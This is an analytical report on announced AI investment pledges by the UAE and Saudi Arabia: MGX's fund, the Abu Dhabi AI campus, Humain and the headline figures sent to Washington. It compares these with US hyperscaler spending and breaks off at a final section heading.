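# Announced AI investment pledges by the UAE and Saudi Arabia

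## The headline figures and how they compare with US hyperscaler spending

In 2024 and 2025 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia became two of the most prominent state investors in artificial intelligence. Both export oil, have large sovereign wealth funds (state-owned investment funds) and want income that does not depend on oil. Official announcements and press reports linked them to AI investments of tens of billions to more than a trillion dollars. Some of that money was for data centres at home and some for shares in American AI companies, but a large part of the biggest sums had no particular connection with AI.

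Mubadala, one of Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth funds, and G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company, both back MGX, an AI investment company founded in 2024. G42 also leads the UAE–US AI campus, a data-centre project that the two governments unveiled in May 2025. In Saudi Arabia, the main institution is the Public Investment Fund (PIF), the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, which launched the AI company Humain in May 2025. The Gulf pledges are usually compared with spending by four American "hyperscalers", companies that run very large data centres: Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Microsoft and Meta.

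### From press report to running data centre

A pledge is a publicly stated intention to invest, and it may not be binding. Realised spending is money the investor has paid out, or equipment that has arrived and works. A figure can also be at one of several stages between the two.

The weakest kind of figure comes from a press report citing unnamed sources, with no public promise behind it. A stated target has an official or a company behind it, though they may face no penalty for missing it. A framework is an understanding between governments about an amount and a list of sectors, often without a schedule or a penalty. Signed finance means lenders or fund investors have contracted to provide the money. Money already spent is stronger still, and the strongest is running capacity, which the industry measures in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW) of power; 1 GW is 1,000 MW.

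One project can be at several stages at once. The UAE–US AI campus has a planned size of 5 GW. According to the UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, construction is under way and the first 500 MW, a tenth of the headline figure, will come online in 2026.

### The two national pledges to the United States

The largest pledges are for investment in the United States rather than the Gulf. The UAE's came first. On 21 March 2025, after its national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, visited Washington, the White House published *Thanks to President Trump, UAE Announces Significant Investments in U.S. Economy* (2025), which describes a ten-year, $1.4 trillion "investment framework" for AI infrastructure, semiconductors, energy and manufacturing. Reuters noted at the time, in *UAE commits to $1.4-T US investment, says White House*, that officials had not shown how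 the deals would add up to that amount and that companies had already announced some of them.

The announcement came with no official breakdown of how much of the $1.4 trillion is for AI, but a few items had dollar figures. The AI Infrastructure Partnership, whose members include MGX, BlackRock and Microsoft, would "seek to mobilize" up to $100 billion. ADQ, another Abu Dhabi fund, and the American investor Energy Capital Partners had a $25 billion initiative for energy infrastructure and data centres. Together these come to $125 billion, or 9% of the framework. Even that overstates Emirati spending on AI, since not all the partners are Emirati and not all the money is for computing. The framework's list of sectors has also grown, to include quantum computing and biotechnology by May 2025 and aviation and healthcare by June 2026.

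During Trump's visit to Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the pledge gained one term specific to AI. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) describes an agreement under which the UAE committed to invest in, build or finance American data centres "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE". In principle, someone could check this condition by counting megawatts.

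Most of the $200 billion of deals in the same announcement is not AI investment. The total includes $60 billion for oil and gas production, $14.5 billion for Etihad Airways aircraft and $4 billion for an aluminium smelter. The largest figure listed, $181 billion, is a forecast of what a cloud-computing programme with Amazon Web Services will add to the UAE's digital economy by 2033, not an investment.

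Saudi Arabia's pledge is even more loosely defined. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment* (2025), from Trump's May 2025 visit to Riyadh, gives no period. When Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman first named the figure in a January phone call with Trump, the Saudi Press Agency reported that it covered four years and included trade as well as investment. The priced items in the White House document total about $283 billion, less than half the headline figure. Half of that is a single package of nearly $142 billion in which Saudi Arabia buys American weapons. Purchases of gas turbines and Boeing aircraft account for another $19 billion.

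Only one item, about 3% of the $600 billion, is plainly a Saudi investment in American AI. The data-centre developer DataVolt plans to put $20 billion into AI data centres and energy infrastructure. The announcement also includes $80 billion of technology investment "in both countries", but five of the six companies behind that investment are American, so some of the money presumably flows to Saudi Arabia.

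On 18 November 2025, sitting beside Trump, the crown prince raised the pledge to "almost $1 trillion of investment, real investment and real opportunity in many areas", as Fox News reported. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Solidifies Economic and Defense Partnership* (2025) repeated the number, again with no period or breakdown. The accompanying deals, which Reuters listed in *US secures $1 trillion Saudi spending commitments spanning nuclear energy to F-35s* (2025), covered nuclear power, critical minerals, fighter jets and tanks. The AI items were a memorandum of understanding with no sum attached and an Nvidia plan to build supercomputers with Saudi partners.

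### Could the two countries pay?

The pledges are very large relative to the two economies. The International Monetary Fund puts annual output at a little under $600 billion in the UAE and about $1.2 trillion in Saudi Arabia. If the UAE spread its pledge evenly, it would invest $140 billion a year, about a quarter of its output, in one foreign country. The whole Saudi pledge equals around four-fifths of a year's output.

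Accumulated wealth is the better test for the UAE. Its ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, put the country's sovereign investment assets at more than $2 trillion in The National's *UAE economy highly resilient, ambassador to US says* (2026). The UAE's pledge would equal as much as 70% of that, which is conceivable over ten years, particularly if the funds count reinvested profits or money moved out of other American assets. Saudi Arabia's pledge seems less plausible because it is larger than all of PIF's assets, which the fund reported at a little over $900 billion at the end of 2024, much of it invested at home.

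Foreign direct investors spent $232.2 billion in 2025 on acquiring, starting or expanding US businesses, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *New Foreign Direct Investment in the United States* (2026). The UAE's pledge, spread evenly at $140 billion a year, would be 60% of that. Direct investment means a lasting stake in a business, by convention at least 10% of the votes, but the announcement doesn't limit the framework to such stakes, so smaller shareholdings could count too.

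Purchases may also count towards the UAE's investment pledges. A US-UAE Business Council progress report listed investments "alongside key UAE purchases involving US industries", according to The National's *US-UAE investment surged in year since Trump visit, report says* (2026). Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's money man pledges accelerated US investment* reports that the council counted more than $100 billion of investment and trade deals since May 2025. That total covers announcements, not payments.

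At about the same time, Khaldoon Al Mubarak, the Emirati official in charge of the framework, and Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, reviewed a report that put the UAE "significantly ahead of its first-year investment targets", according to the UAE Embassy's *UAE, US Deepen Investment in Key Sectors, Building on Foundational Partnership* (2026). The embassy does not give the targets or the amounts. Spread evenly, the pledge would have come to $140 billion in the first year. If the council's count is close to complete, either the first-year target was well below that or the two governments are counting more than the council does.

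### The $1 trillion that the UAE is said to have invested already

Besides the $1.4 trillion pledge, official sources cite another trillion-dollar figure for UAE investment in the US. In July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, eased the rules for the UAE. BIS's explanation in the Federal Register, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, puts the UAE's foreign direct investment in American businesses at more than $1 trillion. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Economic Cooperation* makes the same claim and presents the $1.4 trillion as additional.

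This cannot be right as a statement about direct investment, because no country has $1 trillion of direct investment in the United States. *Direct Investment by Country and Industry, 2025* (2026), the official count from the Bureau of Economic Analysis, which is also part of the Commerce Department, puts all foreign direct investment in the United States at $5.86 trillion at the end of 2025. By ultimate owner, the largest investors were Japan with $827.1 billion, Canada with $819.8 billion and Germany with $706.2 billion.

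The UAE's own direct investment is far smaller, at roughly a thirtieth of the BIS figure. The White House put it at $35 billion for 2023, and Emirates7 reported that the UAE's Ministry of Investment was still citing "more than US $35 billion" in 2026. The bureau's country figures use book values, and market values would be higher, but not thirty times higher.

The most likely explanation is that "investments" became "direct investments" somewhere between a UAE Embassy white paper and the BIS rule. The white paper (UAE Embassy, 2024), published in June 2024, nine months before the pledge, put the country's "investments in the US" at $1 trillion. A total that includes shares, bonds and property held through funds could plausibly be that large for a country with more than $2 trillion of sovereign assets. Either way, the $1 trillion figure predates the pledge, so it is not evidence of progress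 on it.

### Five different figures of $100 billion

Among the figures more closely tied to AI, $100 billion recurs, but it refers to at least five different things. Three of them appear in MEED's *Saudi Arabia plans $100bn AI and data entity* (2024).

Alat is a PIF industrial company, not an AI fund, with $100 billion of backing to make Saudi Arabia a manufacturing hub for electronics and advanced industries. Project Transcendence is a Saudi AI plan that Bloomberg reported in November 2024, citing unnamed sources. Bloomberg put it at $50 billion to $100 billion, but most headlines gave only the upper figure. The two are easy to confuse because Bloomberg reported that Transcendence would copy Alat's structure. The third $100 billion figure belongs to the partnership of BlackRock, Microsoft and MGX, which became the AI Infrastructure Partnership. Its "up to $100 billion" is the total the partners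 hope to mobilise, not MGX's contribution. The White House later listed this partnership under the UAE's $1.4 trillion, although it was already six months old.

When Abu Dhabi set up MGX in 2024, Bloomberg reported that the company aimed to manage $100 billion in assets within a few years.

The newest of the five figures is a count of AI-focused capital at institutions in Abu Dhabi Global Market (ADGM), the emirate's international financial centre. On 8 September 2026, ADGM announced that these institutions had "deployed" $100 billion, but later in the same release it said that entities in the centre "held" more than $100 billion. *Is Abu Dhabi's $100bn AI capital held or deployed?* (Dina, 2026) notes the discrepancy and explains that deployed capital has bought something, while held capital may still be in a fund. Roughly half the total is MGX's fund, which closed at $49 billion in July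 2026, and ADGM's description of the category even includes a reinsurance company's memorandum of understanding.

MGX therefore figures in three of the five, and adding them together would count some of its money more than once.

| Headline figure | Date | Source | Period covered | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MGX: $100bn of assets | March 2024 | Bloomberg | "A few years" | Press report of a target |
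| Alat: $100bn | 2024 | MEED | Not stated | Stated target, with PIF backing |
| AI Infrastructure Partnership: up to $100bn | September 2024 | MEED, White House | Not stated | Stated target, several investors |
| Project Transcendence: $50bn–$100bn | November 2024 | MEED, citing Bloomberg | Not stated | Press report |
| UAE investment in the US: $1.4tn | March 2025 | White House | 10 years | Framework |
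| Saudi investment in the US: $600bn | May 2025 | White House | Not stated | Framework, with some signed deals |
| UAE–US deals: over $200bn | May 2025 | White House | Mixed | Orders, plans and a forecast |
| UAE–US AI campus: 5 GW | May 2025 | UAE Embassy | First 500 MW due in 2026 | Under construction |
| Saudi investment in the US: almost $1tn | November 2025 | White House | Not stated | Stated target |
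| AI capital in ADGM: over $100bn | September 2026 | ADGM | Total at mid-2026 | Part signed finance, part spent; split unknown |

### Hyperscaler spending as a yardstick

Capital expenditure, or capex, is a company's spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. The four hyperscalers' capex totaled about $410 billion in 2025, according to *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (Tom's Hardware, 2026).

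The plans for 2026 are much bigger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, collected them from the companies' October results and investor calls: $220 billion for Amazon, up to $205 billion for Alphabet, about $170 billion for Microsoft and up to $145 billion for Meta. These add up to about $740 billion, which is slightly high because the Alphabet and Meta figures are the tops of ranges. Meta (2026) gave $130–145 billion with its second-quarter results, and Alphabet's range appears to start at $195 billion. Using the low ends of both ranges, the total is about $715 billion. Chang (2026), in *AI spending surge puts tech giants' cash flow under scrutiny*, gives a total of more than $720 billion.

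At $740 billion a year, the hyperscalers would spend $100 billion in about seven weeks. The $100 billion figures were all meant to cover longer periods, but most come with no stated period. If we assume five years, one of them would amount to $20 billion a year, or 2.7% of the hyperscalers' annual rate. Over three years it would be 4.5%, and over ten about 1.4%.

The $1.4 trillion looks more substantial. It works out to $140 billion a year, which is 19% of the four companies' planned spending and roughly equal to Meta's alone. If only the $125 billion of partly AI-related items is counted, the annual amount falls to $12.5 billion, under 2% of the four companies' total.

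Hyperscaler spending has also risen sharply since the pledges began. Chang puts the 2026 total at nearly three times the 2024 level, which implies about $250 billion in 2024. When Bloomberg reported Project Transcendence, $100 billion was therefore worth almost five months of hyperscaler capex, enough to have made a Gulf state a leading builder of AI infrastructure. The same sum would give it a much smaller place in 2026, since the increase in hyperscaler spending from 2025 to 2026 alone, some $330 billion, is more than three times any of the $100 billion figures.

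These comparisons are rough, and the errors run in both directions. Part of the 2026 capex total is still planned rather than reported spending. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter, slightly more than MGX's entire fund, and needs to spend another $63–73 billion in the fourth to meet its target (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*). It may miss that target. The companies' totals also cover more than AI (Amazon's include warehouses), and reporting differs between them. Meta includes principal payments on finance leases, and Microsoft's financial year ends in June.

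The bigger problem is that much of what the Gulf figures include is not construction. MGX has bought stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and it joined the BlackRock-led group that acquired Aligned Data Centers in a $40 billion deal. Both are real spending, but buying existing data centres does not by itself add capacity. Money invested in an AI company may even end up in the hyperscalers' spending figures if the company uses it to rent computing power from one of them.

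It might be fairer to compare a ten-year pledge with what a company has already committed to pay in future years. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's October regulatory filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031. This one company's commitments exceed the entire Saudi pledge, and Alphabet is legally answerable for the filing.

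## The UAE: MGX's fund and the Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi

The UAE is investing in AI mainly through MGX, which buys stakes in companies and data centres, mostly abroad, and G42, which is building a data centre campus in Abu Dhabi. By late 2026, MGX had raised tens of billions of dollars and spent some of it, and the campus was still under construction.

### MGX's $49 billion fund

Abu Dhabi conceived MGX in 2023, soon after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic Deals Power Abu Dhabi’s $100 Billion AI Bet* (2026). MGX is targeting more than $100 billion in assets under management, which include money it invests for others. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the national security adviser whose Washington visit preceded the $1.4 trillion pledge, chairs MGX and controls G42.

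On 1 July 2026 MGX announced that it had closed its first fund at $49 billion, above its target of $45 billion. *Abu Dhabi's MGX Closes $49B AI Fund, Exceeding Target*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that this money consists of commitments. A commitment is a contract to pay when the fund's manager asks, usually over several years as the manager finds investments. The $49 billion is therefore signed finance, only part of which has been spent. MGX has not said how much, though the fund had backed 14 companies by the time it closed.

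The fund also includes money from outside the UAE. *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders* (Dina, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that the investors were regional sovereign wealth funds, global pension funds and other large institutions. Abu Dhabi had never before raised outside money on this scale. *Abu Dhabi's AI investment firm MGX raises $49bn for new fund* (Nagraj, 2026) adds that investors came from the Gulf, North America, Asia and Europe. MGX has not published how much came from Abu Dhabi, and the "regional" sovereign funds could include Abu Dhabi's own. The Emirati share could be anything from a small part of the fund to most of it, so counting the full $49 billion would overstate what the UAE itself has pledged.

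MGX planned to invest up to $10 billion a year over the next few years, according to *阿布扎比MGX募资500亿美元，加码AI基础设施投资*, 卜's Chinese summary of Bloomberg's coverage. At that pace the fund would last about five years, although MGX may well invest faster now that it has more to spend.

The $100 billion of AI capital at ADGM, Abu Dhabi's financial centre, has been described as both "deployed" and "held", a discrepancy that Dina pointed out. *Abu Dhabi's ADGM now holds more than $100B in AI money* (Sergie, 2026) treats it as held, which is probably closer to the truth given the planned pace of investment. MGX's fund accounts for about half the total, and MGX was barely two years old when the fund closed. At up to $10 billion a year, it would still have had more than half of the $49 billion left to invest. Even "held" is generous, since committed money normally stays in the investors' own accounts until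 the manager calls for it.

### Stakes in AI companies and American data centres

In the first five months of 2026, MGX took part in four very large funding rounds.

| Company | Month (2026) | Size of the whole round | MGX's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | January | $20bn | Participant |
| Anthropic | February | $30bn | Co-leader |
| OpenAI | March | $122bn | Co-leader |
| Anthropic | May | $65bn | Participant |

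These totals, from Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026), add up to $237 billion, nearly five times the size of MGX's fund. Most of that money came from other investors. A lead investor negotiates the terms and usually makes one of the larger contributions, but MGX has not disclosed how much it put into any of the four rounds. Reddy reports that MGX was named among the significant investors in Anthropic's May round, also without giving a sum. If MGX kept to $10 billion a year, it supplied at most about 4% of the $237 billion.

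Besides AI developers, the fund has stakes in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the video app TikTok and SpaceX, which merged with xAI after the January round. It also has a stake in Khazna, the Emirati company building the Abu Dhabi campus, so some of the money MGX raised abroad may go into data centres in the UAE.

MGX's best-known infrastructure venture is the AI Infrastructure Partnership with BlackRock, Microsoft and Global Infrastructure Partners. BlackRock (2024) presented the partnership's headline figure of $100 billion as "investment potential", while Dina describes a $30 billion investment vehicle. The partners presumably hope to borrow the difference.

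The partnership and its co-investors completed their purchase of Aligned, the American data-centre company, in July 2026 and committed another $5 billion to it (Rahman, 2026, *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*). The $40 billion price is an enterprise value, which counts a company's debts as well as its shares, so the buyers may have paid well under that in cash. The extra $5 billion is more likely than the purchase price to pay for new capacity.

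MGX has projects in France as well as the United States. In May 2025 it formed a joint venture with the French state investment bank Bpifrance, the AI developer Mistral and Nvidia to build a campus near Paris, which École Polytechnique's *MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral AI, and NVIDIA Launch Joint Venture* (2025) describes as Europe's largest. MGX said in June 2026 that it would expand the project.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

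Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed, attended the unveiling of the UAE–US AI campus on 15 May 2025. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the plan was for 5 GW of data centres on 10 square miles (26 square kilometres), starting with 1 GW. G42 would build the campus and American companies would help operate it. The two governments reserved the computing power for US hyperscalers and approved cloud providers. They presented the location as an advantage, because nearly half the world's population lives within 2,000 miles of the UAE and distance adds delay to online services.

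Stargate UAE is the first 1 GW of the Abu Dhabi campus. G42 is building it through Khazna, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate it. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. The original plan called for about 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in the first 200 MW.

The campus may not keep the Stargate name. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), a Bloomberg article in the Saudi business daily الاقتصادية, reports that OpenAI has scaled back its plans for other Stargate sites outside the United States and that the campus has stopped using "Stargate" for its first phase. OpenAI says it is still making good progress in the UAE.

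### What the campus would cost

The usual figure for Stargate UAE is $30 billion, which appears without a breakdown in *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) notes that G42's own announcement gives no project cost. The partners have therefore not said whether the $30 billion includes chips or who is paying.

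The $30 billion total for the one-gigawatt campus probably includes chips. The buildings, power equipment and cooling for an AI data centre tend to cost around $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt, and chips and other computing hardware make up most of the remainder, so the total would be hard to reach without them. It is also fairly close to Epoch AI's independent estimate of $37.9 billion for the same gigawatt in *OpenAI Stargate UAE*. A vendor's press release, IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026), gives a much lower figure of "up to $10 billion", which it attributes to the partners. That figure might cover the buildings but not the chips.

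Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and OpenAI will use them. If so, the Emirati side is paying much of the initial cost, though G42 could borrow against the project or recover the money from its customers.

If every gigawatt costs $30 billion, the first 200 MW would cost about $6 billion and all 5 GW about $150 billion. These are estimates, not announced budgets. The $150 billion figure is three times the size of MGX's fund and about a fifth of what the four hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. Epoch AI's estimates are about a quarter higher, at $7.6 billion for the first 200 MW and, at the same rate, about $190 billion for 5 GW. The cost per gigawatt could easily vary, since chip prices change and the later sites may need protection from missiles.

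### Was any of it running by December 2026?

The first 200 MW was originally due in the third quarter of 2026, with the full gigawatt to follow within three years, according to UAE Preferred's *Stargate UAE on track for 2026 launch*. By September Khazna was aiming for the fourth quarter. In late October G42 still expected to start the first phase in 2026 but had not given a date.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks data centres using satellite images, company statements and chip supply data, listed the site's current capacity as 0 MW in its 23 November 2026 update. The group's latest image of the site was a year old, which weakens this evidence. The image showed two partly built buildings and no clear sign of work on others.

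The same update projects that both buildings will be operational on 1 December 2026, but this date is also an inference. Epoch AI compared them with a similar data centre in Ajman, another emirate, which was more than a year late and due to open in December. In November 2025 the Abu Dhabi buildings looked three to six months behind the Ajman one but were going up faster, so Epoch AI guessed that all three would be ready at about the same time.

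*The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, Just Security, 2026) cites satellite imagery suggesting that work continued during the war with Iran. But nothing published by late November 2026 showed a working data centre. The buildings also need chips, and only a first batch had reached G42 before the United States eased its export rules in July.

The UAE Embassy's statement that 500 MW would come online in 2026 looks unrealistic, because that is two and a half times the capacity Khazna had scheduled for the year.

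Epoch AI expects the cluster to reach its full gigawatt in January 2028. That would require eight more buildings of 100 MW each, and Epoch AI assumes their construction will be staggered over several months. The finished cluster would have eight times the computing power of the first phase while using five times the electricity, presumably because the later buildings would use newer chips.

### Power supply

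The governments plan to supply the campus with nuclear, solar and gas power. A vendor's press release on IT Business Net estimates that, at full load all year, the first phase would use 2.1 terawatt-hours (TWh) and the full campus 51.7 TWh. This assumes that for every 100 MW used by computers, the site draws another 18 MW for cooling and other needs. The whole UAE used 173 TWh in 2025, so the full campus would add about 30% to national demand.

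*UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026) gives a lower figure, a quarter of current demand. The two figures are compatible, since the planned 5 GW would be roughly a quarter of current demand if it already includes cooling. Actual consumption would be lower in either case, because data centres do not run at full capacity all year.

| Part of the campus | Cost at $30bn per GW | Cost estimated by Epoch AI | Electricity per year at full load | Stage in late November 2026 |
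|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 200 MW | About $6bn (estimate) | $7.6bn | 2.1 TWh | Under construction, due by year-end |
| Stargate UAE, 1 GW | $30bn (reported) | $37.9bn | 10.3 TWh | First 200 MW under construction |
| Whole campus, 5 GW | About $150bn (estimate) | No estimate | 51.7 TWh | Mostly a plan, with the layout under review |

The consultancy Wood Mackenzie forecast in March 2026 that all UAE data centres would use just over 6 TWh in 2030, up from about 3 TWh in 2025. Stargate UAE alone would use about 7.2 TWh a year if it ran at 70% of full load. According to IT Business Net, the forecast covers ordinary rented data-centre space, such as banks and telecoms companies use, not projects like Stargate. Planners who rely on the forecast could badly underestimate how many new power stations and grid connections the campus will need.

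### The war with Iran and the redesign

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. Iranian attacks in March damaged two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The strikes disrupted banking, payments and consumer services, and Amazon advised customers to consider moving their work out of the Middle East, according to CSIS's *What the Iran War Is Costing Joint Gulf-U.S. Ambitions for AI*. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's sites in Bahrain again. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September.

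Iran has also threatened the campus itself. In April its armed forces released a video with a map of the site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." The location was not public at the time, but two people familiar with the matter later confirmed it to Reuters. The campus is close to Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and which Iran has targeted during the war.

On 11 September Reuters reported that the UAE was revising its plans for the campus, citing six people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives. Four of them expected a network of data centres across the country instead of one campus. The first phase would go ahead at the original site, with some added protection. Officials were considering putting later data centres underground, and some of the most sensitive ones, such as those holding military data, inside mountains.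 Other measures under discussion included missile and drone interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete and extra backup power and cooling.

G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" but that the project's details were under "continuous review" for security and resilience. This is not really a denial, since the first phase can be on schedule while the government redraws the other 4 GW. According to The Straits Times, Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or how the changes would affect the cost and timetable.

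An adviser to data-centre operators in the region told Bloomberg that local investors had not been put off, while some international investors were pressing on and others were waiting. Pure DC, a British data-centre developer, paused investment decisions on its Abu Dhabi expansion, according to Responsible Statecraft, which also reports much higher insurance costs. Khazna said in September that it had seen no slowdown in customer demand. It has an obvious interest in saying so, but its statement doesn't conflict with Pure DC's pause, since existing customers may stay while new investors hesitate.

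### Would the campus still make commercial sense?

Before the war, the economic case for the UAE was mainly about speed. GovAI's *Does the UAE Have an Advantage in Building Data Centers?* found that the total cost of building and running a hypothetical 100 MW data centre would be similar in the UAE and the United States. The paper called this estimate provisional, partly because nobody had yet built a data centre that large in the UAE, and left out differences in how long it takes to connect especially large sites to the grid.

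In a second model, which does include time, connecting a 100 MW data centre in the UAE before the war took about 22 months on average, compared with two years in the United States. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy cite this model in Just Security, and it appears to be the one in the appendix to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

The three researchers then added the effects of the war, using three assumptions that they describe as relatively conservative:

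- construction takes six months longer;
- shipping disruption raises construction costs, other than for computing equipment, by 10%;
- war insurance costs 0.5% of capital expenditure each year.

With these changes, they found that returns on a UAE data centre would probably fall below those on an American one. The delay alone would put the UAE data centre about four months behind the American one instead of about two months ahead, and a data centre earns nothing until it is connected. Insurance on a $30 billion project would cost $150 million a year.

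The result is plausible because the UAE's advantage was already small. If costs were about equal and the UAE was only slightly faster, a small added cost or delay would be enough to erase that advantage. The assumptions may be too mild if the government builds underground and adds air defences. But they would be too harsh for later phases if the war ended soon, since shipping and insurance costs would presumably fall.

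Lower returns would not necessarily stop the UAE, because a government that wants computing power for its own use, or closer ties with Washington, can accept less profit than a private company would. But it would still need customers, and Winston Ma, an investor and New York University professor quoted in the same Bloomberg article as Khazna, warned that without long-term commitments from Western cloud companies, the Gulf's giant projects could become high-tech real estate without servers.

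## Saudi Arabia: Project Transcendence and Humain

The $100 billion figure for Project Transcendence comes from a single Bloomberg article, *Saudi Arabia plans $100 billion AI powerhouse to rival UAE tech hub* (Nair, Martin and Ludlow, November 2024). It reported that the state-backed venture would fund data centres and startups and bring skilled people to the kingdom, and that it might grow out of an AI hub that PIF and Google were already planning. PIF and Google intended to invest $5 billion to $10 billion in the hub, which was the most concrete part of the plan. That is at most a fifth of $50 billion, the low end of Bloomberg's range for the whole project.

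The Saudi government did not immediately respond to Bloomberg. Middle East AI News' *Saudi government plans $100 billion AI and data infrastructure group* describes rumours of such a company at an investment conference in Riyadh the week before, but no announcement followed. MEED recalled a similar rumour from earlier in 2024 that the government would launch a $40 billion AI fund, which it did not present at its September AI summit. None of these articles quotes a Saudi official on the name or the sum, and there appears to have been no official confirmation since.

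### Is Humain the same project?

Humain, which PIF launched six months after the Bloomberg report, fits much of what Bloomberg's sources described. They spoke of a national champion at least as big as G42 that would team up with large technology companies, and Humain has tried to become one. This resemblance does not show that Humain and Project Transcendence are the same project or that Humain inherited the $100 billion budget.

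In November 2026, PIF and the state oil company Aramco described Humain's launch, businesses and goals in a joint press release. The release, reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), mentions neither Project Transcendence nor $100 billion. The 3 GW of data centres that Humain is targeting would cost about $90 billion at the $30 billion per gigawatt reported for Stargate UAE. The similarity to the earlier $100 billion figure is probably a coincidence, since Bloomberg's sources gave no capacity for Project Transcendence.

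### Humain's owners and targets

Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman, who chairs PIF, announced Humain in May 2025, according to Economy Middle East. The company builds data centres, rents out computing power and develops AI models, including an Arabic one called ALLaM. Its chief executive is Tareq Amin, a former Aramco executive.

PIF now owns 51% of Humain and Aramco owns 49%. The two signed a non-binding term sheet in October 2025, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *"أرامكو" تكمل الاستحواذ على 49% من "هيوماين" بضخ 9.9 مليار ريال* (2026), and completed the deal on 1 November 2026. Aramco is to contribute about $2.6 billion in cash during 2026, along with computing and other digital assets. The press release doesn't give a value for those assets, so Humain's valuation can't be calculated from the cash alone. The Saudi state also owns most of Aramco, so the deal spreads the cost between state bodies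 more than it brings in outside money.

Humain's 2030 target for computing capacity rose by more than half between September and November 2026. In September, the company was still aiming for 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, according to *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion* (Hancock, 2026). The November press release gives a 2030 target of 3 GW but doesn't explain the increase, which might reflect Aramco's assets or a looser way of counting.

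The 2034 target may rest largely on one site. MEED Projects' *Humain* lists a planned 6 GW campus at Al-Saad, about 130 km east of Riyadh, valued at $47.9 billion, and reports no progress as of May 2026. In October, Humain was still only inviting bids for a 100 MW data centre there, with an option to expand to 200 MW. MEED's *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre* (2026) estimates that contract at $1 billion. This works out at about $8 billion per gigawatt for the campus and $10 billion for the data centre, too little to include the chips.

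### The deals with American companies

| Partner | Date | What the companies announced | Value | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | May 2025 | Up to 500 MW over five years, starting with 18,000 chips | Not given | Plan |
| AMD | May 2025 | 500 MW within five years | $10bn | Deal, terms not public |
| Amazon Web Services and Nvidia | November 2025 | 150,000 chips in an "AI Zone" in Riyadh | Not given | Deal, terms not public |
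| xAI and Nvidia | November 2025 | A 500 MW data centre for xAI | Not given | Signed, terms not public |
| Nvidia | November 2025 | Up to 600,000 chips over three years, in Saudi Arabia and the US | Not given | Plan |
| AMD and Cisco | November 2025 | A joint venture for up to 1 GW by 2030 | Not given | Joint venture, first systems live |
| Nvidia | October 2026 | Up to 84 MW, about 27,000 chips | Not given | Larger part awaits final agreements |

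The AMD, Amazon and xAI deals were all in place when *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang earnings call namechecked Saudi AI company Humain* (Kahn, 2025) was published. The article also lists a 200 MW partnership with the chipmaker Qualcomm. Adding the rows together would be a mistake. Nvidia is to supply the chips for xAI and the Riyadh zone, so both probably overlap with the 600,000 chips, and the AMD joint venture builds on the May agreement.

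It is hard to tell how much of this is binding. Most of the capacity figures are maximums, and outsiders cannot work out the minimum Humain has to buy without seeing the contracts. The November 2025 announcements from Amazon (2025) and Humain end with a warning that actual results "may differ materially" from expectations, but such wording is routine and would not release Humain from a signed order. The chips also need American export approval, which the Commerce Department gave for tens of thousands of them that month.

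In 2025 Humain outlined a $10 billion venture capital fund for AI companies around the world, but had not launched it by September 2026. Amin said the fund could start by the end of the year and be larger than planned. According to Hancock, it would back only companies that agree to do some of their computing in Saudi data centres or to employ people in the kingdom. The fund could therefore help Humain find customers, although customers it has paid to attract are weaker evidence of demand than those that come unprompted. A separate vehicle, Humain Limitless, would invest in AI companies within Saudi Arabia.

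### How much is running?

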